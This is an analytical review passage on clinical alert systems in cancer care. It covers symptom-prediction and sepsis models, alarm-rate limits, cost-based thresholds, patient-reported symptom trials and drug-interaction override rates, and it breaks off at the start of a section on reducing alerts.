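A 10% alarm rate for each of nine symptoms produces about 90 alerts per 100 treatments. In the test data, at least one alert preceded 35.7% of treatments, with an average of 2.5 alerts for each flagged treatment. If the nine kinds of alert had occurred independently, 61% of treatments (1 − 0.9⁹) would have had at least one. The share was lower because the same patients tend to be at risk of several symptoms at once.

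The test data covered 5,570 treatments over about 27 months. Clinicians would have had to consider about 74 flagged treatments a month, compared with 21 if alarms had been limited to 10% of treatments overall. Yuan and colleagues simulated two ways of keeping to that limit.

| Method | Alarm rate for each symptom | Risk threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overall limit | 10% | Different for each symptom (22.9% for nausea) | Alerts before 35.7% of treatments |
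| Equal number of alerts for each symptom | 1.11% | Different for each symptom, and higher than without a limit | Higher PPV, lower sensitivity |
| Same risk threshold for each symptom | Varies | 41% | Higher PPV for seven symptoms, no alerts for nausea or anxiety |

Allowing the same number of alerts for each symptom ensures that none is left out, but each symptom gets very few. If 1.11% of treatments trigger a nausea alert and nausea worsens after 9.2% of treatments, sensitivity for nausea cannot exceed 12%, even if every alert is correct. Some treatments would trigger alerts for more than one symptom, so fewer than 10% of treatments would trigger any.

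The common threshold triggers alerts for the highest predicted risks. If the predictions are well calibrated, no other way of allocating the same number of alerts would catch more deteriorations. But nausea and anxiety worsened least often, and the models never predicted a risk as high as the 41% threshold for either, so neither triggered any alerts. A clinician who received no nausea alerts for months might wrongly conclude that no patients were at risk.

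Catching the most deteriorations is the right aim only if all nine are equally important and equally preventable. Suppose one patient has a 25% risk of worse nausea and a drug would halve it, while another has a 42% risk of drowsiness and advice would reduce it by a tenth. Acting on the nausea would prevent about 12 deteriorations per 100 such patients, and acting on the drowsiness about 4. Under the common threshold, only the drowsiness would trigger an alert. Doctors already prescribe anti-nausea drugs according to the chemotherapy a patient receives, so the benefit of adding more is uncertain, but the example shows why risk alone is a poor basis for allocating alerts.

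It is more troubling that the common threshold would remove all anxiety alerts. Yuan and colleagues found a clear link between alerts and emergency department visits for only three of the nine symptoms. The link was strongest for anxiety, where the odds of a visit were 2.66 times as high after an alert. The researchers suggest that a hospital could give some symptoms more weight than others, which would require clinicians to decide how much each one matters.

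The problem grows as hospitals add more predictions. *An intelligent machine learning model for real-time early detection* (Grant, Kabir and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier Princess Margaret system that also predicted death within a year, low blood counts and kidney injury. The system predicted laboratory-measured outcomes best, with an AUROC of 0.913 for anaemia compared with 0.706 for pain. If a limit on alarms favoured the most predictable events, anaemia alerts could use it up, even though a routine blood test would show the anaemia anyway.

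### One threshold for 82 cancer centres

Ontario evaluates its cancer centres partly on how many patients complete the symptom questionnaire, so comparable data exist across the province. Yuan and colleagues used these data to test the models on 77,003 treatments at 82 other centres. The average AUROC ranged from 0.67 for anxiety to 0.73 for drowsiness, close to the results at Princess Margaret. But the AUROC varied widely between centres, from 0.64 to 0.80 for drowsiness and from 0.32 to 0.77 for appetite.

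An AUROC of 0.32 is worse than chance. When a patient at that centre whose appetite got worse was compared with one whose appetite did not, the first had the lower predicted risk about two-thirds of the time. Alerts would have mainly flagged the wrong patients, whatever the threshold.

Some of this spread is due to small numbers. If a centre had 60 treatments with complete ratings and five of them preceded a loss of appetite, the estimate for a model with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.27. With 82 centres, chance alone would produce a few very low values. But for six of the nine symptoms, the researchers estimated that between 46% and 67% of the variation reflected real differences between centres. None of the characteristics they examined explained where performance was poor, so the province could not simply exclude, say, rural hospitals.

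A single 22.9% threshold for nausea across Ontario would treat patients with the same predicted risk alike, but alarm rates would differ between centres. If the model overestimated risk at one centre, staff there would receive too many alerts. Setting a separate threshold for each centre would equalise the alarm rates, but two patients with the same risk could then get different care depending on where they lived.

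Even with equal alarm rates, alerts would be less useful at centres where the model has a lower AUROC. Suppose that nausea worsens after 9.2% of treatments at every centre, every centre has a 10% alarm rate, and the scores of patients with and without worsening follow bell curves of equal width. The PPV would then be about 26% at an AUROC of 0.72, 15% at 0.60, and 9.2% at 0.50, the same as for patients chosen at random. Staff at the centres with the lowest AUROCs would do the same amount of work for much less benefit, and would have good reason to stop reading the alerts.

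Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the models at each centre and adjusting them where necessary. An average centre would be slow to detect a decline. The 82 centres averaged about 35 eligible treatments a month each. If as many ratings were missing as at Princess Margaret, a centre would record only about two cases of worse nausea a month. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 35% to 25% would require about 260 cases before the change and 260 after it, by the usual formula with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false warning. Each group would take more than 11 years to collect. Small centres would have to pool their outcomes with similar hospitals and rely locally on measures available sooner, such as the alarm rate and the share of missing questionnaires.

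### Silent deployment of the emergency-visit model

The symptom study used only past records. The Princess Margaret team has also tested a related model, which predicts emergency department visits, in silent deployment. *Prospective silent deployment and evaluation of an intelligent machine learning model* (Kabir, He and colleagues) reports that the model scored 676 treatments in March 2024, of which 60 (8.9%) preceded an emergency visit. At a stated alarm rate of 10%, the AUROC was 0.66, the PPV 0.33 and the sensitivity 0.22.

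These numbers do not fit together. A sensitivity of 0.22 means that the model flagged about 13 of the 60 treatments that preceded a visit. With a PPV of 0.33, those 13 must be a third of all alerts, which gives

alerts = (60 × 0.22) / 0.33 = 40, and alarm rate = 40 / 676 = 5.9%.

A 10% alarm rate would have produced about 68 alerts. If 13 of them had been correct, the PPV would have been 19% instead of 33%.

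The difference may have arisen because the team chose the threshold on older records, where it flagged 10% of treatments, and fewer patients reached it in March 2024. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If each treatment had a 10% probability of an alert, the number of alerts would usually be within about 15 of the expected 68. Alternatively, the 10% may refer to a different set of treatments from the PPV and sensitivity. If the first explanation is right, the silent run exposed a weakness of setting an alarm rate in advance. Once staff convert that rate into a fixed risk threshold, the actual rate changes with the patients and the data.

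The performance figures are also imprecise. With 13 correct alerts, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 34% for sensitivity and 20% to 48% for PPV. One month was long enough to check that the model worked with live data, but too short to show how many emergency visits it would miss over a year.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston did a longer silent run of a model that predicted emergency visits within 30 days among patients at its breast and genitourinary cancer clinics. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes 14,465 sets of live patient data over 77 days. The AUROC was 0.76, down from 0.80 on the original test data. The researchers suggest that the drop may reflect a lower rate of emergency visits, but a lower rate alone would not change the AUROC, so the patients or their data had probably changed in other ways too.

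The most useful discovery in Houston was a fault in the model's connection to the health record, which sharply reduced the number of predictions for two weeks. Because of that drop and a rise in the population stability index, staff could find and repair the fault without waiting 30 days to see who went to the emergency department.

The Houston team also checked subgroups. Among Hispanic patients, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.71, a drop of exactly 0.10, which is the threshold for a warning under the monitoring rules. The confidence interval for the later figure was 0.66 to 0.76, so the true decline may have been smaller or larger. The researchers concluded that the model was stable and equitable across groups, but that conclusion seems too strong given this result.

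In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) also found that models at Stanford performed differently on live data than on past records. Their software lets a hospital run a model silently, track its performance and later test whether it changes care. Clinicians must see the output for that last test, because a silent run cannot show whether a nurse will have time to act on the alerts or whether patients will benefit.

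### Alerts based on symptoms that patients report

Trials of a simpler kind of alert help to fill this gap. The hospital asks patients how they feel and notifies a nurse when an answer meets a fixed rule, so it doesn't need a trained model to predict symptoms. An alert about severe pain also cannot be false in the usual sense, since the patient does have the pain, but the nurse may not need to act on it.

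The STAR trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested this approach with 766 patients who had advanced cancer. *Electronic Systems for Patients to Report and Manage Side Effects* reports that nurses received an email when a symptom worsened by 2 points or reached a set level of severity. Patients with computer experience could report from home, and the others reported at the clinic. The trial gave clinicians no instructions on how to respond. Nurses still acted on 77% of the alerts, for instance by giving advice over the phone or arranging medication, according to the JAMA report quoted in Healthcare Economist's *A cancer tool to improve survival* (2017).

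*Remote Oncology Care*, a review of electronic symptom reporting, reports that quality of life improved for 34% of patients who used it and 18% of those with usual care. Fewer of them made emergency visits (34% compared with 41%), and their median survival was longer (31.2 months compared with 26.0). Patients with little computer experience benefited most. These results are encouraging for routine care, but all of the patients attended one specialist hospital.

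PRO-TECT, led from the University of North Carolina (UNC), tested weekly symptom reporting at ordinary cancer practices. According to UNC Lineberger's *Electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life*, it enrolled 1,191 patients at 52 practices in 26 states. Practices using the system asked patients about seven symptoms, including pain, vomiting and shortness of breath, and nurses received alerts about severe or worsening ones. These patients had a better quality of life and fewer emergency visits than those receiving usual care, but UNC's *Home based monitoring improves quality of life* (2025) reports no overall difference in survival.

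The survival gain in STAR may therefore depend on the hospital, the patients or the treatments of the time, or it may be partly due to chance. The benefits for quality of life and emergency visits are better supported because they appeared in both trials. Neither trial can separate the effects of the alerts and the questionnaires, which may prompt patients to seek help or give doctors more to discuss at the next appointment. In STAR, nurses and oncologists also received a printed record of the patient's symptoms at each visit.

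In a survey of 57 PRO-TECT nurses, described in The Cancer Letter's *Cancer patients, clinicians find value in electronic real-time symptom reporting*, 75% found the information useful for patient care, but some felt they received too many alerts. Mazza, Dueck and colleagues (2024) later used the trial's data in *Optimization of alert notifications in electronic patient-reported outcome (ePRO) remote symptom monitoring* to look for alerts that were probably not urgent and could be held back. Ethan Basch, who led the trial, told Oncology Nursing News (2023) that clinics should change nurses' duties to give them time for symptom monitoring.

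A recent German trial, PRO B, recorded the alerts in more detail. *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of results for 909 women at 52 centres. Women in the monitored group filled in a weekly questionnaire, and clinic staff had to phone them within 48 hours when their answers showed a marked decline. Of 24,180 follow-up questionnaires, 3,019 (12.5%) led to an alert.

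Staff contacted the patient after 2,559 of the alerts. Of those contacts, 48.5% required no intervention, and a telephone consultation resolved the problem in another 44.2%. Excluding patients already in hospital, about 40% of all alerts led to some form of help, far below the 77% in STAR. The difference may be due to PRO B's alert rules, which also covered declines in daily and social life. A nurse can do less about these than about vomiting or pain.

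After six months, fatigue was 5.4 points lower in the monitored group, on a scale where a difference of 3.3 points matters to patients. Part of the 5.4-point difference may not be due to the alerts. The women completed the first questionnaire after learning which group they were in, and those in the monitored group already reported less fatigue. The analysis adjusted for these first scores, but Karsten and colleagues advise caution because more women dropped out of the comparison group (26.7%) than the monitored group (14.3%).

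PRO B also cannot show how nurses would cope with widespread use. The average centre received fewer than two alerts a month, and *Providers’ perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring* notes that centres received an allowance for each patient they enrolled. A clinic with 200 patients reporting every week would get about 25 alerts a week at the same alert rate, and it might not be paid for the extra calls.

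Stricter rules reduce the number of alerts, but even severe symptoms are usually not followed by an emergency. *Patients' daily reporting of symptoms via mobile application reveals a significant difference* cites a study in which 8.7% of patients with an alert for a severe symptom needed acute care within seven days, three times the 2.9% among those without. Relieving severe pain is worthwhile even if the patient would have stayed at home, so emergency visits alone are a poor measure of the alerts' value.

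Missing data also affects fixed rules, because a patient who stops reporting cannot trigger an alert. In the same study, only a quarter of patients were still reporting daily after six months. In PRO B, which sent automatic reminders, patients returned about 90% of weekly questionnaires at both six and twelve months. A hospital that uses fixed rules therefore needs to monitor the response rate, just as one that uses a prediction model needs to monitor missing blood tests.

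Hospitals could combine a fixed rule with the Toronto models. The rule detects symptoms that are already severe, which the models leave out. The models could identify patients while their symptoms are still mild, in time to prevent severe ones, but no trial has yet shown that acting on those predictions helps.

### Setting a threshold by harm and benefit

A limit on alerts protects staff time. It does not show at what risk a patient would gain from an intervention. Decision analysis provides a rule for this. Let p be the patient's risk, B the benefit of acting when the patient would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of acting when the patient would not. Harm here includes cost, side effects and wasted time. Acting is worthwhile on average if

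p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

If a needed action does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The risk threshold in SHIELD-RT implies this nine-to-one ratio, although the Duke team did not derive the threshold this way.

Costs from Stanford can serve as a fuller example. Keller, Schuessler and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients*, studied emergency visits and unplanned admissions during the first 180 days of drug treatment. Patients who needed such care cost $7,441 more on average than those who did not. The researchers assumed that a hospital could prevent 35% of preventable events. Suppose for simplicity that an extra clinic visit costs $200 and prevents 35% of all events. For a patient who would otherwise need acute care, the visit saves an average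 of 0.35 × $7,441 = $2,604, or $2,404 after its own cost. The threshold is then

200 / (200 + 2,404) = 7.7%.

If the visit prevented only 10% of events, the average saving would be $744 and the threshold would rise to 27%. The right threshold thus depends heavily on how well the intervention works, which the model's AUROC does not measure. The example also leaves out the patient's suffering, and counting it would lower the threshold. But patients who need acute care are often sicker and would have cost more anyway, so preventing the event might save less than $7,441, which would raise the threshold.

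Limiting workload can lead to far fewer alarms than setting a threshold based on costs. In the silent run at Princess Margaret, 8.9% of treatments preceded an emergency visit, so the average risk was already above the 7.7% threshold in the cost example. A hospital using that threshold might have offered extra visits after hundreds of the 676 treatments, while a 10% alarm rate would have allowed them after 68.

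By the same formula, a workload limit implies a value for care. With a threshold of 22.9%, the Toronto team would in effect be treating one needed action against nausea as worth 0.771 / 0.229, or 3.4, needless ones. The common threshold of 41% reduces this to 1.4, only because the number of available alerts has changed, since nausea would be just as unpleasant and the treatment just as effective in both cases.

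Yuan and colleagues used a related method, decision curve analysis, to check whether their models would be useful at different thresholds. It calculates the net benefit per patient:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients or treatments and t is the threshold. For nausea at 22.9%, the counts in the earlier table give 317 − 796 × 0.297, or about 81 per 10,000 treatments. The alerts would therefore provide the same benefit as 81 needed actions and no unnecessary ones. This gain is modest, but acting after every treatment would do more harm than good at that threshold.

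The models were useful only at some thresholds. For fatigue, using the model was better than intervening for every patient or for none at thresholds between 7% and 42%. For depression, the range was only 23% to 30%. If the intervention for depression were a short conversation, with little cost or risk, a clinic might reasonably want a threshold of 10%, but offering the conversation to every patient would then work at least as well as using the model. The common threshold of 41% is above the range for depression, where using the model would be no better than doing nothing.

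Staff time still limits how many alarms a clinic can handle. Keller and colleagues budgeted for a quarter-time nurse to review alerts and cited data showing that 88% of symptom alerts take ten minutes or less. If the nurse has ten hours a week and an alert takes 7.5 minutes on average, the clinic can handle 80 alerts a week. For a clinic that gives 800 treatments a week, that is one alert for every ten treatments.

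A clinic could combine the two methods by first setting a threshold for each symptom based on the harm and benefit of the intervention. If more patients are above these thresholds than the nurse can see, the nurse should first see those with the largest expected benefit, and the clinic should record how many others it left out so that it can judge what another nurse could achieve. If the nurse can see 80 patients in a given week but only 50 are above the thresholds, the clinic should send 50 alerts, because sending 30 more would mean intervening where the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

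## Sepsis scores and drug-order warnings: evidence on alert fatigue

Princess Margaret's oncologists limited alarms because they expected that too many would cause alert fatigue. Hospitals have longer experience with two other kinds of alert, sepsis scores and warnings about drug orders. Studies of both have found large numbers of false or unnecessary alerts, but few have measured whether clinicians pay less attention as a result.

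### Why general sepsis scores work poorly during chemotherapy

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. Chemotherapy raises the risk because it damages the bone marrow, which makes white blood cells. Patients with too few neutrophils, the white cells that first attack bacteria, have neutropenia, and an infection can kill them within hours. *The role of specialized hospital units in infection and mortality risk reduction* (Carmen, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2019) describes people with blood cancers as susceptible to life-threatening infections after chemotherapy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality among sepsis patients in general.

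The usual signs of infection are unreliable in people being treated for cancer. Those with neutropenia often have no fever or pus. Others have a fever caused by a drug, a transfusion or the tumour itself rather than by an infection. CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's modified immune cells to attack the cancer, can set off an immune reaction that looks very much like sepsis, with fever, a fast heartbeat and low blood pressure.

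In *Prognostic accuracy of SOFA, qSOFA and SIRS criteria in hematological cancer patients*, Probst, Schalk and colleagues (2019) tested three standard scores on 450 patients, 180 of whom had sepsis, at three German hospitals. The SIRS criteria give a point each for an abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white-cell count. SOFA rates the function of six organ systems, and qSOFA uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. On each score, at least two points count as a positive result.

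| Score | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS | 86% | 24% | 43% | 0.57 |
| SOFA | 64% | 74% | 65% | 0.69 |
| qSOFA | 42% | 91% | 76% | 0.67 |

In this study, 40% of the patients had sepsis, and a positive SIRS result raised the probability only to 43%. Of the patients with a false positive result, 90% had an abnormal white-cell count. The SIRS criteria define any count below 4 billion cells per litre as abnormal, and the median in this study was 0.9 billion. At least half of the patients therefore already had one of the two points needed for a positive result, and a fast heartbeat was enough to add the second.

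SOFA has a similar weakness, because it gives points for a low platelet count, which chemotherapy also causes. This affects research as well as alerts, because most studies of sepsis models use the Sepsis-3 criteria. These criteria count a patient as septic if SOFA rises by two points around the time doctors order cultures and antibiotics. Doctors routinely order both for a fever after chemotherapy, so a fall in platelets could make a patient without sepsis count as septic.

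Few studies have evaluated sepsis scores in cancer inpatients or transplant units, and Probst and colleagues tested simple bedside scores rather than a machine learning model. The main figures for the Epic Sepsis Model come from all inpatients and emergency patients, with no separate results for people with cancer.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

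In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of each site's patients who developed sepsis. The alarm rates in this table are calculated from the study's other figures.

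| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alarm rate | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would send far fewer alerts but miss more than 40% of sepsis cases. If MetroHealth used Michigan's threshold of 14, its clinicians would get many more false alerts. The sites differed this much even though all four had retrained the model on their own data. With sensitivity fixed, the alarm rate varied almost fourfold. The Toronto team instead fixed the alarm rate and let sensitivity vary.

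MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral hospitals, where patients stayed longer and more often developed sepsis after admission. Wong and colleagues think this kind of sepsis is harder to predict. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern at Mass General Brigham, where AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients who develop sepsis while in hospital for intensive chemotherapy or a transplant probably resemble the ward and intensive care patients more than the emergency patients.

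The 60% sensitivity leaves out some of the most urgent cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores varied too much. They then excluded patients who became septic within that hour, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If these patients count as missed, sensitivity falls to between 42% and 54%. This exclusion matters especially for people on chemotherapy, because hospitals commonly aim to give them antibiotics within an hour if they arrive with a fever.

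The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because a sepsis alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this effect was small. The opposite happened at Duke, where extra visits prevented the predicted events and made correct alerts look false.

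Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently. Among 198,494 encounters, AUROC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition. But the number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across three official definitions, and PPV ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%. Changing the definition could therefore nearly halve or double a hospital's PPV without any drift.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

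The PPV figures in the table count each patient once. A clinician who receives repeated alerts will find that a much smaller share of them are correct.

Suppose a patient's score, calculated every 15 minutes, stays above the threshold for the 24 hours before sepsis begins. This is one true positive if we count patients, but 96 separate predictions if we count every score. If a prediction is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, the last 16 are true positives and the other 80 are false positives.

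With this four-hour limit, Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 2% to 4%. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. The range was 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit, and 4 to 8 if sepsis could occur at any time during the stay. Many of these scores can come from the same patient, because one patient can produce dozens of high scores in a day. Hospitals would not have a nurse reassess the same patient every 15 minutes, but the figures show that a single high score is a poor predictor of sepsis in the next few hours.

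Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a model both by patient and by prediction, using the same 31,951 encounters at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. The model ran silently, with a threshold of 25. Evaluation by patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one, while evaluation by prediction gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

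The patient-level method favours the model because it uses information that nobody has in advance. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which discarded any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but the median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alert.

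The gap was much smaller elsewhere. AUROC fell from 0.89 by patient to 0.84 by prediction at Mass General Brigham, and from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.86 at Wong and colleagues' four sites. Tufts had not retrained its version of the model on local data. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. High scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, and this pattern raises AUROC when all hours are pooled but not when each hour is scored separately. Both choices probably lowered the result, so 0.62 is a poor guide to what other hospitals would find.

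The better method depends on what the hospital does with an alert. Patient-level figures are relevant if a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but if every alert interrupts a nurse, prediction-level figures are closer to what the nurse experiences.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Hospitals often reduce interruptions by silencing further alerts about a patient for a fixed period after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduced their number. The positive predictive value (PPV) remained low because silencing removes repeated alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

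The rule can also keep clinicians from being alerted to a change in the patient's condition. Suppose a patient on chemotherapy triggers an alert at 10:00 and a nurse finds nothing wrong. At noon the patient's blood pressure begins to fall and the score jumps from 30 to 70. The system will not send another alert until 18:00, six hours after the decline began.

The risk is greatest soon after arrival. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Sepsis began within the first 12 hours in 72% of cases. An alert on arrival would therefore prevent further alerts during much of the period when sepsis is most likely to begin.

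When Tuttle and colleagues suppressed repeat alerts for eight hours in their prediction-level analysis, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alerts early, which then block the alerts closer to onset. Because staff did not see the model's alerts, the calculation could not include what they would have done after the first one. A nurse who began hourly checks might have noticed the patient's decline without a second alert.

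A hospital could end the silent period early after a large rise in the score. It could also count the sepsis cases that begin during silent periods to see whether eight hours is too long for its patients.

### Accurate alerts that come too late

Lead time is the interval between an alert and the event it predicts. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) measured it for version 1 of the model, using 145,885 encounters from 2023 at two county emergency departments in Houston. Clinicians received alerts in 7,183 of these encounters, and in 2,253 of those (31.4%) the patient had sepsis at some point during the stay.

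That PPV is higher than version 2 achieved at any of Wong and colleagues' four sites, but it includes alerts sent after sepsis had begun, which their study did not count. In Houston these alerts made up half of the 2,253, and the median lead time was zero, so a correct alert can still give the doctor no new information.

Ostermayer and colleagues report that 550 patients became septic within six hours after an alert. They give a sensitivity of 14.7% for this period, but they left out 1,703 septic patients whose alerts came at other times. Including those patients lowers the sensitivity to 10.1%. Elsewhere in the study, they report that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, which would make the sensitivity 20.7%. By either count, at least three-quarters of septic patients had no alert in that period.

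The alert's design may explain part of the delay. It appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so a high score could go unseen. Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers used only scores from before treatment.

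Version 2 does better. Wong and colleagues compared its alerts with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, defined as an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and the median lead time, counting only patients the model detected, was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. In Oregon, the model had practically no lead time over clinicians for at least a quarter of those patients.

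A very early alert may not be useful either. A quarter of the detected patients in Oregon first crossed the threshold more than 81 hours before sepsis began. An alert that early may only show that the patient is generally very ill, and a doctor would have little reason to start antibiotics.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result suggests that it sometimes did.

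There is little evidence that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of the Epic model that suggested better outcomes, with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. That study compared periods before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes. If doctors became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

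### Warnings about cancer drug orders

Oncologists also receive alerts when they order drugs. In *Do drug interaction alerts … affect clinician behavior?*, Weingart, Zhu and colleagues (2014) studied a system at two cancer centres that checked new chemotherapy orders against each patient's other medicines. The system produced 29,592 alerts in about 14 months, but only 1,518 (5%) were of high or medium severity.

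Clinicians changed what they did after 224 of those 1,518 alerts (14.8%). Some of these alerts concerned a potentially fatal combination of the painkiller meperidine with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, a type of antidepressant. If clinicians saw every alert, including minor ones, they received 132 alerts for each time they changed what they did.

Clinicians who overrode an alert did not always ignore it. Among those who gave a reason, 54.6% planned to monitor the patient and 15.1% to adjust the dose, while 24.5% wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination. Clinicians may not have followed through on these plans, and a doctor in a hurry may choose whichever reason closes the alert window fastest.

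Alerts that give specific advice can have a larger effect. *The effect of a Clinical Decision Support System on the frequency of dose adjustments of anticancer drugs* examined an alert that recommended a dose for patients with poor kidney or liver function. The share of orders adjusted according to guidelines rose from 21% to 34%. It rose from 11% to 46% for patients with liver problems but did not change significantly for those with kidney problems. Doctors had already been receiving a general alert about kidney function, so the new one may have given them less new information.

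*Implementation and feasibility of DPYD-guided fluoropyrimidine use in a gastrointestinal oncology clinic* describes an even narrower alert. Some people inherit variants of the DPYD gene that slow the breakdown of fluoropyrimidines, a common group of chemotherapy drugs, and a normal dose can poison them. Pharmacists received 22 alerts about patients with such a variant and recorded a dose adjustment for 19 of the alerts. That response is far better than the one Weingart and colleagues found, but all 22 alerts concerned the same four patients.

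At the other extreme, an alert at one children's cancer programme appeared for an estimated 93.4% of chemotherapy plans. *A Case Study* (2025) traces this to a labelling error. The alert was meant to catch plans that did not match a patient's clinical trial, but every plan carried the hospital's name as a label, and every trial record listed that label as not allowed. Each clinician received only about 17 of these alerts a year, but still had good reason to dismiss them, because they appeared for almost every plan whether or not it matched the trial.

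### What an override rate measures

Hospitals often treat a high override rate as evidence of alert fatigue. But the rate depends on the quality of the alerts as well as on how clinicians respond:

Override rate = (1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

Here q is the share of alerts that call for a change to the order, r₀ is the share of unnecessary alerts that clinicians override, and r₁ is the share of necessary alerts that they override. If 10% of alerts are necessary and clinicians judge every alert correctly, they will override 90%. If 40% are necessary and clinicians override half of those along with all the unnecessary ones, the override rate is 80%, although many more patients are at risk.

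*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies outside oncology, found that average override rates varied widely, from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Two studies found high override rates, but reviewers disagreed with the overrides far more often in one than in the other. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function,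 and reviewers judged 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate.

These figures allow a rough estimate of r₁, assuming that the reviewed overrides were typical and that every alert the prescribers accepted was necessary. Per 1,000 alerts, this gives:

| | Severe interactions | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 118 | 218 |
| Overridden, reviewers disagreed | 28 | 552 |
| Overridden, reviewers did not object | 854 | 230 |
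| Share of necessary alerts overridden (r₁) | 19% | 72% |

The hospital with the higher override rate apparently missed far fewer necessary alerts. The exact gap is uncertain because the two groups of reviewers used different standards, but it is large enough to matter. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* describes a study with a similar contrast, in which about 60% of all overrides were appropriate but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related alerts were.

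A high r₁ does not prove alert fatigue, since a prescriber may disagree with the advice or not know why it matters. The kidney study gives some evidence of fatigue. Prescribers who received 20 alerts or fewer over three years overrode 70% of them on average, while those who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. The second group may have overridden more because they treated more patients with long-standing kidney disease and knew their needs well. However, reviewers judged overrides appropriate slightly less often among the clinicians who overrode most, which does not suggest better judgement.

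A stronger test of alert fatigue would follow the same clinicians over time and compare their responses to equally useful alerts. The oncology studies counted responses but didn't test attention in this way. The sepsis studies don't provide this evidence either. Tuttle and colleagues consider 24 false alerts for each true one probably unsustainable, but nobody at Tufts saw those alerts. We therefore don't know how much attention cancer clinicians lose, although the number of unnecessary alerts is reason enough to reduce them.

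### Reducing the number of alerts

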